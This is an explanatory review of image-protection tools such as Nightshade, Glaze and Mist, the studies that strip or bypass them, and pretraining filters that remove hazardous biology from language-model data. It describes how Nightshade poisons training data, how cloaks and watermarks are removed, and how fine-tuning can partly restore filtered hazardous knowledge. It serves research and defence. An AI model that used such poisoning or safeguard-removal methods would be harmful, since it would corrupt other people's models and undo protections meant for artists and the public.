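Nightshade is meant to damage models that train on scraped images. It poisons the training data so that, for example, a model asked for a dog draws a cat.

Poisoning can work even against a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures because few of those pictures concern any one word, as Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade*. In the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million images, they found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. To corrupt what a model learns about dogs, a poisoner only has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs and related things.

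The crudest method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but software that checks captions against images catches most of them. Nightshade hides the mismatch:

1. It selects captions that are strongly about dogs and finds the real dog photo that belongs to each.
2. It has an image generator produce typical pictures of cats.
3. It cloaks each dog photo so that its latent representation resembles that of a cat picture.

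People see a dog with a correct caption, but a model trained on the image learns to associate the word "dog" with cat-like features. Each poisoned image also affects the model more than an ordinary one does, because the poisoned images all shift it in the same direction, while normal dog photos vary a great deal and shift it in different directions.

The researchers tested Nightshade on a model they trained from scratch with 1 million images, and on Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, each of which they trained further with 100,000 new images. For each of 121 objects and styles, they asked the poisoned model for pictures and checked whether it drew the right thing. With 50 poisoned images, it drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a successful attack needs about 100. Poisoning "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy"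 and "husky". A version of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

The figure of 100 comes from small training runs and may not apply to larger ones. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the clean ones, averaging 2% of the clean images related to the word. If that ratio held for a word with 240,000 related images, a poisoner would need about 4,800. In the most dramatic result, the researchers poisoned 250 words in SDXL with 100 images each. The model's pictures of everything got worse, and its image-quality score fell below that of a 2017 system. But this took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far higher proportion than artists could expect to reach in a web-scale dataset.

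### Protecting one artist or deterring every scraper

Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard are meant to protect individuals by making their own images hard to copy or edit. An illustrator can benefit from Glaze even if nobody else uses it. The benefit depends on how much of the illustrator's work a mimic can find without a cloak.

Developers' test results differ on how much uncloaked work it takes to defeat a cloak. Glaze still got an 87.2% success rating from artists when three-quarters of the mimic's training pictures were uncloaked. In Van Le and colleagues' tests with four photos per person, the share of generated images without a detectable face fell from 63% to 29% when two of the photos were uncloaked. With three uncloaked photos it was 8%, almost the same as with no protection. Artists' ratings and a face detector measure different things, so the results aren't directly comparable.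 Still, established artists have years of work online, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a mimic can copy them from pictures collected before Glaze existed.

Nightshade aims to make scraped data risky enough that developers respect opt-outs or pay for licences. This deterrence would also help artists who never used the tool, but Nightshade doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning a model on a particular illustrator's pictures. Glaze can't deter developers in this way. When the Nightshade researchers used Glaze's method to poison a general model, they needed about 800 images per word, roughly as many as with plain mislabelling.

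Deterrence, unlike individual protection, depends on other people. Enough owners have to poison the same word, and scrapers have to collect their images. It also helps if the owners choose the same wrong meaning, because images poisoned with different meanings would probably weaken each other's effect. A film studio with thousands of pictures of one character could do this alone, and Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney might poison "Cinderella". Independent artists would have to coordinate. Interest at least was high, with 250,000 downloads of the tool in the first five days.

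Finally, Nightshade only deters developers if cleaning poisoned data costs more than buying licensed data. If they learn to detect Nightshade cheaply, the threat disappears. The researchers argue that a picture's owner still benefits in that case, because a developer who filters out the poisoned picture doesn't train on it.

### Will a cloak work on a model its maker has never seen?

Researchers call it transfer when a cloak computed on one model also works on another. Transfer is possible because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. The table compares the developers' results when the two models matched and when they didn't.

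| Tool | Measure of success | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Artists rated the protection successful | 93.3% | Over 90%, with cloaks from two other encoders |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Generated image had no detectable face | 63% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 62%, with cloaks from version 1.4 |
| Nightshade | Model drew the wrong thing | 91% on SDXL | 72–80%, with poison from three other models |

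Computing a cloak on several models at once can improve transfer. When Van Le and colleagues used three versions of Stable Diffusion, their success rate on version 2.1 rose to 70%. Glaze also disrupted Scenario, and Anti-DreamBooth disrupted Astria, both commercial services whose models the researchers couldn't inspect.

These results exaggerate how well cloaks transfer between models, because the models tested were often closely related. Hönig and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 use the same encoder. A cloak that targets the encoder therefore hardly has to transfer between those two.

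*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier cloaks, including PhotoGuard, on newer commercial editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The cloaks almost never worked. The companies keep these models' weights private, and finding the right changes by trial and error would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per image.

Salman and colleagues expected something like this in 2023. They wrote that no cloak transfers perfectly, and proposed that developers offer a cloaking service for their own models and train later models to keep responding to old cloaks. That would solve the technical problem only for models whose developers took part.

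MIRAGE, a tool built by Nasery and colleagues, targets the content filters of commercial image editors rather than the image generators. These filters check uploaded pictures for prohibited content, such as gore or nudity, before editing begins. MIRAGE uses several open models to compute a cloak that makes the filter classify an innocent photo as prohibited, so the editor refuses the request whatever the prompt. The researchers report success rates above 88% on the editors of all three companies tested. Because the method relies on a filter, it gives no protection against someone who runs an open model without one.

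## Do image cloaks survive attempts to remove them?

Image cloaks usually don't survive attempts to remove them. Since 2021, researchers have removed or bypassed cloaks on portraits, artworks and photos, often with ordinary image software. The Glaze team accepts that no cloak will work forever but argues that an imperfect one still helps artists. The dispute began with cloaks against face recognition, which came first.

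### Why a published cloak can't keep up

Several of Glaze's developers had earlier built Fawkes, a tool that let people cloak their photos before posting them so that face-recognition companies couldn't identify them. According to *Fawkes* (2020), a system trained on cloaked photos would learn the wrong features for a person's face and then misidentify that person in uncloaked photos. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, came out in January 2021.

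Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no such tool could protect people for long, because the user has to act first. They described a game in which, each round, the user posts newly cloaked photos and the company adds them to its collection. If the company finds a training method in round 5 that defeats the cloaks from rounds 1 to 4, it can train on those older photos alone. The user can switch to a better cloak in round 6 but can't change the copies the company already holds.

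Old photos also stay useful, since a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A cloak therefore fails if the company has even one method that defeats it, including any invented years later. Security researchers call this a second-mover advantage for the company.

The experiments testing this argument used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Each run cloaked every photo that one person had "posted", and the results were averaged over 20 people. The cloaks worked against a standard face-recognition model, which misidentified cloaked users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who hadn't used a cloak.

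One way a company can get around this is to run the public cloaking tool on photos it already has and train its model to treat the cloaked and clean versions as the same face. In tests, a model trained this way had no higher an error rate for cloaked users than for anyone else. A detector trained on such pairs caught 99.8% of cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

The company can also wait for a face-recognition model that the cloak doesn't fool. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, barely affected any model except the one its developers had targeted. An update in April 2021 fooled several more, but it failed against MagFace, a model from the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a face-recognition model that the researchers made from CLIP, an image model OpenAI released the same month as LowKey.

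Updating the cloak didn't protect people who had already used the old one. One model's error rate was 100% when all of a person's photos had the new Fawkes cloak, but 6% when half of them still had the old one. A single uncloaked photo was enough to break the protection.

These experiments used curated photo collections and only one person cloaking at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. The comparison with art is also inexact, because a face-recognition company wants to identify people for decades and can wait for better models, whereas someone who wants fake commissions in an illustrator's style may want them this week. A cloak that lasts a year could still help against that person if it works when the artist posts the picture.

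### Testing the artists' tools

Hönig and colleagues tested whether Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth work on that day. They assumed that the artist had cloaked everything online, which favours the tools. They chose five historical artists, including Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five contemporary ones whose work probably made up little of the model's training data. For each artist, they cloaked 18 images at the tools' strongest settings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these images with a popular script not designed to defeat cloaks, and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

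They did this once with the cloaked images as they were and once after each of four kinds of purification, or cloak removal:

- *Gaussian noising* adds random noise, which disturbs the cloak's carefully computed pattern.
- *DiffPure* has a diffusion model partly redraw the picture.
- *Noisy upscaling* adds noise and then uses a model made for enlarging images to repaint the fine detail.
- *IMPRESS++* is a more complicated search for a clean version of the picture, and it needs access to a generator's inner workings.

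Paid online raters then compared two pictures made from the same prompt. One came from a model trained on the cloaked images and the other from a model trained on the originals. Five raters judged each pair for quality, and in a separate study five raters judged it for style. The success rate for one artist is

success rate = votes for the picture from cloaked training ÷ (10 prompts × 5 raters)

If the cloak made no difference, the votes would split evenly and the rate would be 50%. A very strong cloak would push the rate close to zero.

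Mist almost perfectly protected one contemporary artist, identified only as A3, but noisy upscaling alone removed nearly all of the benefit. Without purification, the picture from cloaked training won 0 of 50 votes for quality and 3 of 50 for style, an average of 3%. After noisy upscaling, it won 30 of 50 for quality and 17 of 50 for style, an average of 47%.

The table shows the average success rates across all ten artists.

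| Tool | Quality, no purification | Style, no purification | Quality, noisy upscaling | Style, noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Noisy upscaling was the most effective method, with a median success rate above 40% for each tool. It requires little skill and uses software that was available before the cloaks were released.

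Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues report that raters preferred imitations from models trained on Glazed art to those from models trained on uncloaked art about 30% of the time, although the Glaze paper's results implied at most 10%. In the Glaze team's tests, 6% of imitations from cloaked art succeeded and 4% of those from uncloaked art failed. A cloaked imitation could win a comparison only if it succeeded or its rival failed, so it should have won at most 6% + 4% = 10% of the time.

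The 30% figure matches the style ratings, and the quality figure was 22%. The two teams also asked different questions, since Glaze's artists judged whether an imitation had worked and Hönig's raters chose between two pictures. Still, both figures are more than twice the limit. Hönig and colleagues think the likely cause is a small difference in fine-tuning scripts, and artists cannot control which script a mimic uses.

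A mimic can also try all four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. This raised the average success rates to between 51% and 62%. Each comparison picture came from a single attempt, so scores above 50% don't mean that cloaked art trained a better model.

Some artists kept more protection than others. For the contemporary artist A1, noisy upscaling scored only 12% on quality and 30% on style against Glaze. But the model imitated A1 badly even from uncloaked images, so Glaze may have contributed little to those low scores. The tools don't show artists how well protected they are.

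Ten artists is a small sample, and the raters weren't experts. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge the pictures, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Ordinary viewers are a reasonable substitute if the concern is artists losing customers, because most customers aren't experts either.

### Training a program to find and remove cloaks

Anyone who can download a cloaking tool can make as many before-and-after examples as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such examples to train a program that attacks Glaze and Nightshade, the tool that poisons training data. The program detects the cloak in a new picture, estimates its pattern and subtracts it. It flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean ones. A single version could recognise cloaks from several tools.

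This is a serious problem for Nightshade, which is meant to deter developers from using scraped art. In small tests, about 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a model's output for one word. If a detector that misses 0.02% of poisoned images did as well on the open web, artists would have to post about 500,000 of them for 100 to get past it. Real training sets are messier than a test set, so a detector would probably miss more, but the gap between 100 and 500,000 is very large.

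LightShed also weakens the makers' fallback argument that a developer who throws out a poisoned picture at least doesn't train on it. A developer who can restore the picture doesn't need to throw it out.

LightShed's removal step may be less dependable than its detection. In a later user study by another group, people compared pictures from models trained on LightShed-cleaned images with pictures from models trained on images that had never been cloaked, and judged the former worse in over 85% of comparisons. That study used Mist instead of Nightshade and had only 15 participants. LightShed's code is available only on request and only for research, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had described the basic approach four years earlier.

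### Removing cloaks with general image editors

LightShed is a purpose-built tool, but by 2026 an attacker no longer needed one. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and the image model in GPT-4o, and prompted them in plain words to clean the pictures up. They didn't adapt the models to any particular protection.

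Eight case studies covered six protections. Three were on Mist. The table gives the main results for the other five, using the model that best combined removal of the protection with picture quality.

| Protection | What the score measures | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, a cloak against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| SIREN, a coating that reveals training on an artist's images | Generated images traced to the coated ones | 100% | 2% |
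| PRC, a watermark for AI-made images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring, another watermark for AI-made images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE, a watermark for any existing image | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

The title overstates these results. Tree-Ring and VINE mostly survived the general method, though cropping weakened both. VINE's pattern was concentrated near the edges of the picture, and trimming a thin strip from them cut detection to 7%. For Tree-Ring, detection fell to 18% when the researchers added cropping to UnMarker, an existing tool for removing watermarks. Watermarks on AI-made images are a form of output control, but once the file is public, their owners have the same problem as artists who cloak their work.

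The evidence on Mist is mixed. In one case study, researchers trained a model on 19 cloaked Van Gogh paintings and used an automatic classifier to identify the style of its pictures. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1% of the pictures before clean-up and 75% after, but was its first guess for only 4% even after clean-up. In the user study, which used photos of cats, participants usually found pictures from models trained on GPT-4o-cleaned photos more fitting than pictures from models trained on photos that were never cloaked. But this small study found no significant difference in quality between training on uncloaked photos and training on Mist-cloaked photos that hadn't been cleaned, so it can't establish how much protection there was to remove.

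*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why general models work so well. When a cloak doesn't transfer to the attacker's model, that model rebuilds the picture from what it learned in training about how pictures look, and the new version loses the cloak's fine pattern. The attacker can then use any editor on the rebuilt picture, including the one the cloak targeted. One person could also do this once and share the clean copy.

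Zhao and colleagues tested six cloaks on 2,100 editing tasks. They computed the cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed them with a tool based on FLUX, which has a different design. They measured how closely each edit matched the edit of the uncloaked photo using PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel score on which higher means closer. For a cloak called AdvPaint, the clean-up raised the score from 13.8 to 19.4. Uncloaked photos that went through the same clean-up scored 19.6, so almost none of the cloak's effect remained. PhotoGuard and Mist held up somewhat better, at 17.5 and 17.9. When the researchers halved how visible the cloaks were allowed to be, every cloak scored 19.4 or above after clean-up, so protection that lasts even a little longer requires a more visible cloak.

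The clean-up also restored style mimicry. For three artists, an automatic classifier recognised the right style in 0.7% of imitations from Mist-cloaked art, 99.3% after clean-up and 99.7% from uncloaked art. Hönig and colleagues avoided such automatic scores because they considered them unreliable for style, but unreliability probably doesn't explain so large a change.

Many people won't need to remove the cloak. Zhao and colleagues uploaded cloaked photos directly to several popular editors, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and all of them produced edits about as good as those from uncloaked photos. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a count over many images, but Nasery and colleagues also found that older cloaks almost never worked on new commercial editors.

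A cloak can even help the editor follow instructions. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that edits of cloaked images sometimes matched the prompt better, because the changed pixels gave the model more freedom to redraw the picture. Zhao and colleagues' data contain a similar pattern for Step1X-Edit, a newer open editor. Edits of uncloaked photos scored 20.4 for matching the prompt. With three different cloaks, all computed on that same editor, the scores were 20.6 to 21.3, although the cloaks distorted the pictures badly.

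Such a cloak stops the editor from preserving the original photo but still lets it carry out the request. This may be enough for someone who wants to keep their face out of a fake scene, if the face comes out unrecognisable. It helps little if the attacker mainly wants the requested scene.

### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team responded to Hönig and colleagues in 2024. They confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection from version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, but pointed out that it also damages the art. The method adds noise to a picture and has a model guess what the noise obscured, so the more of the cloak it removes, the more of the artist's own detail it loses. In the team's tests, the damage was worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures.

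Hönig and colleagues' numbers give this some support. After noisy upscaling, raters still preferred the imitation from uncloaked art in about 60% of the comparisons involving Glaze. That is a real difference, but a customer looking for a cheap imitation might not care. The Glaze team first tested their own version of noisy upscaling, which made the attack look weaker than it was. The code that Hönig and colleagues later shared produced better pictures.

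How well removal works depends on the art style, but artists can't rely on their style for protection because one that resists one removal method may be vulnerable to another. The Glaze team found that flat, smooth styles such as anime were the most vulnerable to noisy upscaling. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), however, they had reported that IMPRESS, an older removal method, was least effective on smooth-surfaced styles such as realism and romanticism.

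That 2023 response also pointed out that IMPRESS had been tested on Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles image models already know. IMPRESS worked much less well on the living artists Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun. The criticism was sound, and Zhao and colleagues later found that attackers who used IMPRESS often got worse edits than if they had done nothing. But the criticism doesn't apply to noisy upscaling, which had almost the same success rate for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

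The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes aimed at noisy upscaling. It held up better than earlier versions in the sample pictures they published, but samples are much weaker evidence than a study with raters. Hönig and colleagues had already found that version 2.0 failed against noisy upscaling, though they tested it on only one artist. They accept that 2.1 targets their methods, but note that it doesn't protect pictures already in circulation and that attackers can adapt again.

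The deeper disagreement is about whether to offer artists an imperfect tool at all. The Glaze team compares cloaks to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team says artists know the fight will continue and will re-cloak their pictures when a new version of Glaze comes out.

I think the comparison breaks down at one point.

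An updated cloak protects only the files the artist posts afterward, whereas an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer, even against viruses that got past it before. Re-cloaking a portfolio may be worth the trouble for a working artist because it helps against a mimic who arrives later and finds only the new versions, but it does nothing about a mimic who saved the old ones.

### Can a better cloak last?

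The changes that pictures commonly go through when people share them aren't the main threat to cloaks. *PREEMPT* (2026) tested cloaks and watermarks against such changes and found that both remained largely effective. Zhao and colleagues' results are less reassuring. JPEG compression barely weakened the cloak AdvDM, raising the PSNR of later edits from 15.7 to 16.3, but it undid much of another, DiffusionGuard, raising it from 15.2 to 18.4. How well a cloak survives compression evidently depends on its design.

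Deliberate removal is much harder to withstand. Pleimling and colleagues tried to build cloaks that would survive the team's own attack by running the clean-up model while computing the cloak, so that the cloak could adjust to it. They tried this for UnGANable with 17 images they had already managed to clean, and the attack still worked on 83% of them. For SIREN, the share of images that could be traced still fell from 99% to zero. In both cases, the computation stopped making progress once it included the clean-up model. The team made only these two attempts and was mainly interested in the attack, so the results don't rule out a better method.

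Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, took a different approach. They noticed that most cloaks add too much fine grain compared with a natural photo. People don't see it, but it stands out when a program sorts the picture's detail into bands, from broad shapes to the finest texture. Removal tools are good at stripping out exactly this kind of grain. BlurGuard therefore blurs the cloak, by different amounts in different regions of the picture, and adds a penalty to the usual cloaking calculation:

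penalty = the largest value, over all bands b, of |log(P_b(cloaked) / P_b(original))|

Here P_b is the strength of the detail in band b. The penalty is zero if a cloak leaves every band as strong as before, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it doubles the strength of the finest band and leaves the others unchanged. The program searches for a cloak that disrupts the editor while keeping this penalty low.

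The researchers applied seven removal methods to each cloaked picture and counted only the result worst for the cloak. The table shows how much edits of the cloaked pictures differed from edits of the originals, measured by FID. A higher FID means more disruption. AdvDM attacks the denoiser, and SDS is a related method that takes less computation.

| Cloak | Before removal | After the best removal | Share kept |
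|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect, but it started out much weaker than the others and finished only about 10% ahead of AdvDM. Its lead was larger in other tests. For edits that replace the background around a face, it scored 162.9 after removal, and the next best cloak scored 133.8. Adding BlurGuard's method to Mist raised Mist's score after removal from 91.0 to 137.9 and made the cloak less visible by most measures.

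This is progress against known removal methods, but none of the seven was designed to counter BlurGuard. An adaptive attacker could use BlurGuard to produce training examples for a removal model, as LightShed's developers did with Nightshade. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that giving each user a secret random element might hinder this tactic, because examples from one person's cloak wouldn't help against another's. They knew of no tool that did this, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who waits for better models.

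### Do cloaks mislead artists or put off attackers?

Critics say cloaks give people a "false sense of security". They worry that someone who would have kept a picture offline will post it because they trust the cloak, and end up worse off than with no tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and Hönig and colleagues both make this argument, but neither team surveyed users to find out whether this happens. The Glaze team also offers no evidence for its belief that most artists understand the risks.

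The available numbers don't settle the matter. People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's developers, but that doesn't show what anyone posted afterward or would have posted anyway. The warning probably applies more to private photos than to portfolios. An illustrator who needs clients has to put work online with or without a cloak, so misplaced trust in one changes little. Someone deciding whether to post pictures of their children can choose not to.

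What artists hear about cloaks also matters, because those who know that a cloak can fail can use one without relying on it. Shan and colleagues wrote in the original Glaze paper that they were "under no illusion" that it would remain future-proof, and described it as a stopgap until laws caught up. In a University of Cambridge announcement about LightShed, Foerster said that researchers must tell artists they are still at risk.

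There is even less evidence about attackers. Shan and colleagues report that several groups tried to get around Glaze within three months of its release, so some people will put effort into defeating a cloak. One of these groups used a method that can imitate a style from a single picture, and Glaze held up in initial tests. None of these studies counted the mimics who gave up when their first imitation came out garbled, or who moved on to an artist without a cloak. These are the people a weak cloak could stop, and they may well exist, particularly among hobbyists with older software.

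The test of Nightshade would be whether developers have changed how they collect data because of it, and the studies of removal contain no example of a developer doing so. In March 2025, OpenAI restricted some requests for the styles of living artists after ChatGPT users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. But this limited what the finished model would produce, and it followed a public controversy, not damage to the training data.

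## Does removing hazardous material from training data make a model safer?

Filtering training data is more robust than cloaking images because the developer who filters the data also runs the training. Removing hazardous biology from the data does reduce a language model's knowledge of it, and an attacker needs a lot of fine-tuning to restore that knowledge. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, and a filter broad enough to remove everything dangerous would probably remove a lot of ordinary science too.

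### How a filtering pipeline works

Nobody can read a whole modern training set, and having a large language model read it costs too much. The set that EleutherAI used for *Deep Ignorance*, its filtering study, had 410 million web documents in the main phase of training alone. The researchers therefore ran a cheap test on everything and a more expensive one on whatever the cheap test flagged:

1. A keyword search screens every document. To build the list, a language model pulled technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and kept those relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of them to raise a flag and went straight into the training set.
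2. A classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. It should let through a public-health page that mentions pathogens only to tell people to cover their coughs.
3. The program removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. It replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier approved, so that the model still sees about as much science as before.

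The classifier was a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge can also appear in lectures or exams, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the examples. They removed any document that the classifier gave at least a 1.05% chance of being hazardous. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

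### How much harmless text a filter removes

Engineers judge a filter by two numbers:

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

A filter with low recall leaves hazardous text in the training set, and one with low precision removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set, EleutherAI's keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous text (its recall), and 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous (its precision).

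Suppose a training set has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The table shows what three filters would do to it.

| Filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 98%, precision 44% | 980 | 20 | 1,247 |
| Recall 98%, precision 12% | 980 | 20 | about 7,400 |
| Recall 80%, precision 90% | 800 | 200 | 89 |

The middle row is probably closest to what the keyword list did in practice, because the list flagged 8.4% of the web documents, or about 8,400 in every 100,000. Few of those can have been hazardous, since the classifier removed only 0.94% of the web documents when the researchers set it to remove those it rated more likely hazardous than not. The list looked more precise on the test set because more than a third of the documents there were hazardous, and a list raises more false alarms for each hazardous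 document it catches when such documents are rare.

A random sample of the listed terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". A page explaining how vaccines work could easily contain two of these, and the keyword list alone would discard it. The classifier is meant to keep such pages in the training data.

### What the filtered models knew

EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch to test the effect of filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 data-centre chips. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mixture richer in scientific papers.

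The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. Its four-choice questions cover weapons-related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other language models could answer them from the choices alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the others, and the highest-rated one counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

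| Filter | Hazardous biology, choices shown together | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

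When each answer was rated separately, the filtered models scored about at chance. When the answers were shown together, they stayed around 10 points above chance, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering didn't reduce general ability. The small gains in the last column come mostly from one test, which asks for the final word of a passage, so they don't show that filtering improves models.

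To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, from the same collection of papers as the test's questions. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is still a small attack in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. EleutherAI points out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and compiling truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much effort a real attacker would need.

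Filtering did nothing to stop the models from using information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract of the right paper, and filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filter therefore offers less protection when the model can search the web, or when the attacker already has the papers and wants help using them.

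The researchers also trained a filtered model on deliberately false biology, hoping to confuse it further, but this gave no clear benefit and sometimes raised its hazard score. They then examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic text removed, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

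### How a three-point drop becomes a 33% reduction

In the same month, a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction.

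The figure comes from measuring both scores against chance. A model that knows nothing still gets 25% on a four-choice test, so only the part above 25% counts:

share of the advantage kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering removed 33% of the model's advantage over guessing. This is a fair measure, but it makes a small change sound large. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 12 answers in every 100 before filtering and 8 after. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. By the same calculation, EleutherAI's best filter on the multiple-choice version removed half of its model's advantage, although the two teams used different models and questions.

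Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose at the threshold they chose. When they filtered more aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

Their trouble with classifiers is also informative. They tried six methods, from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each text. They scored five of the six with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1:

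F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sonnet scored 0.96, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. They also tried having Sonnet double-check the small model's choices. This two-step filter scored best on the test set but didn't help in training, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than the unfiltered one. This is probably because the test set contained text written by a language model, which differs from real web documents. A high score on such text is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on the web.

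### Filtering passages instead of whole documents

When a mostly harmless document contains a few dangerous sentences, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the harmless text too or leave the dangerous sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

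A token's meaning depends on its neighbours. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and all of "insert the catheter" is medical, not just the last word. To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each responding to a particular kind of text. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that drew a weaker response. Running this on an entire training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions.

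They tested two ways of using its results. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared a filtered model with unfiltered models that were equally bad at predicting medical text:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to do equally well on medical text

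For the largest models, document filtering slowed learning of medical text about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. After full training, the model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams, and a filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token removal slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had little effect on its other scores.

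Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because those are the models that matter most. But the 7,000 figure describes how much the model failed to learn in training, and doesn't directly measure how hard it would be for an attacker to teach it medicine later.

Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse ordinary ones notably more often. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, although the filtered models were poor at telling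 one medical field from another.

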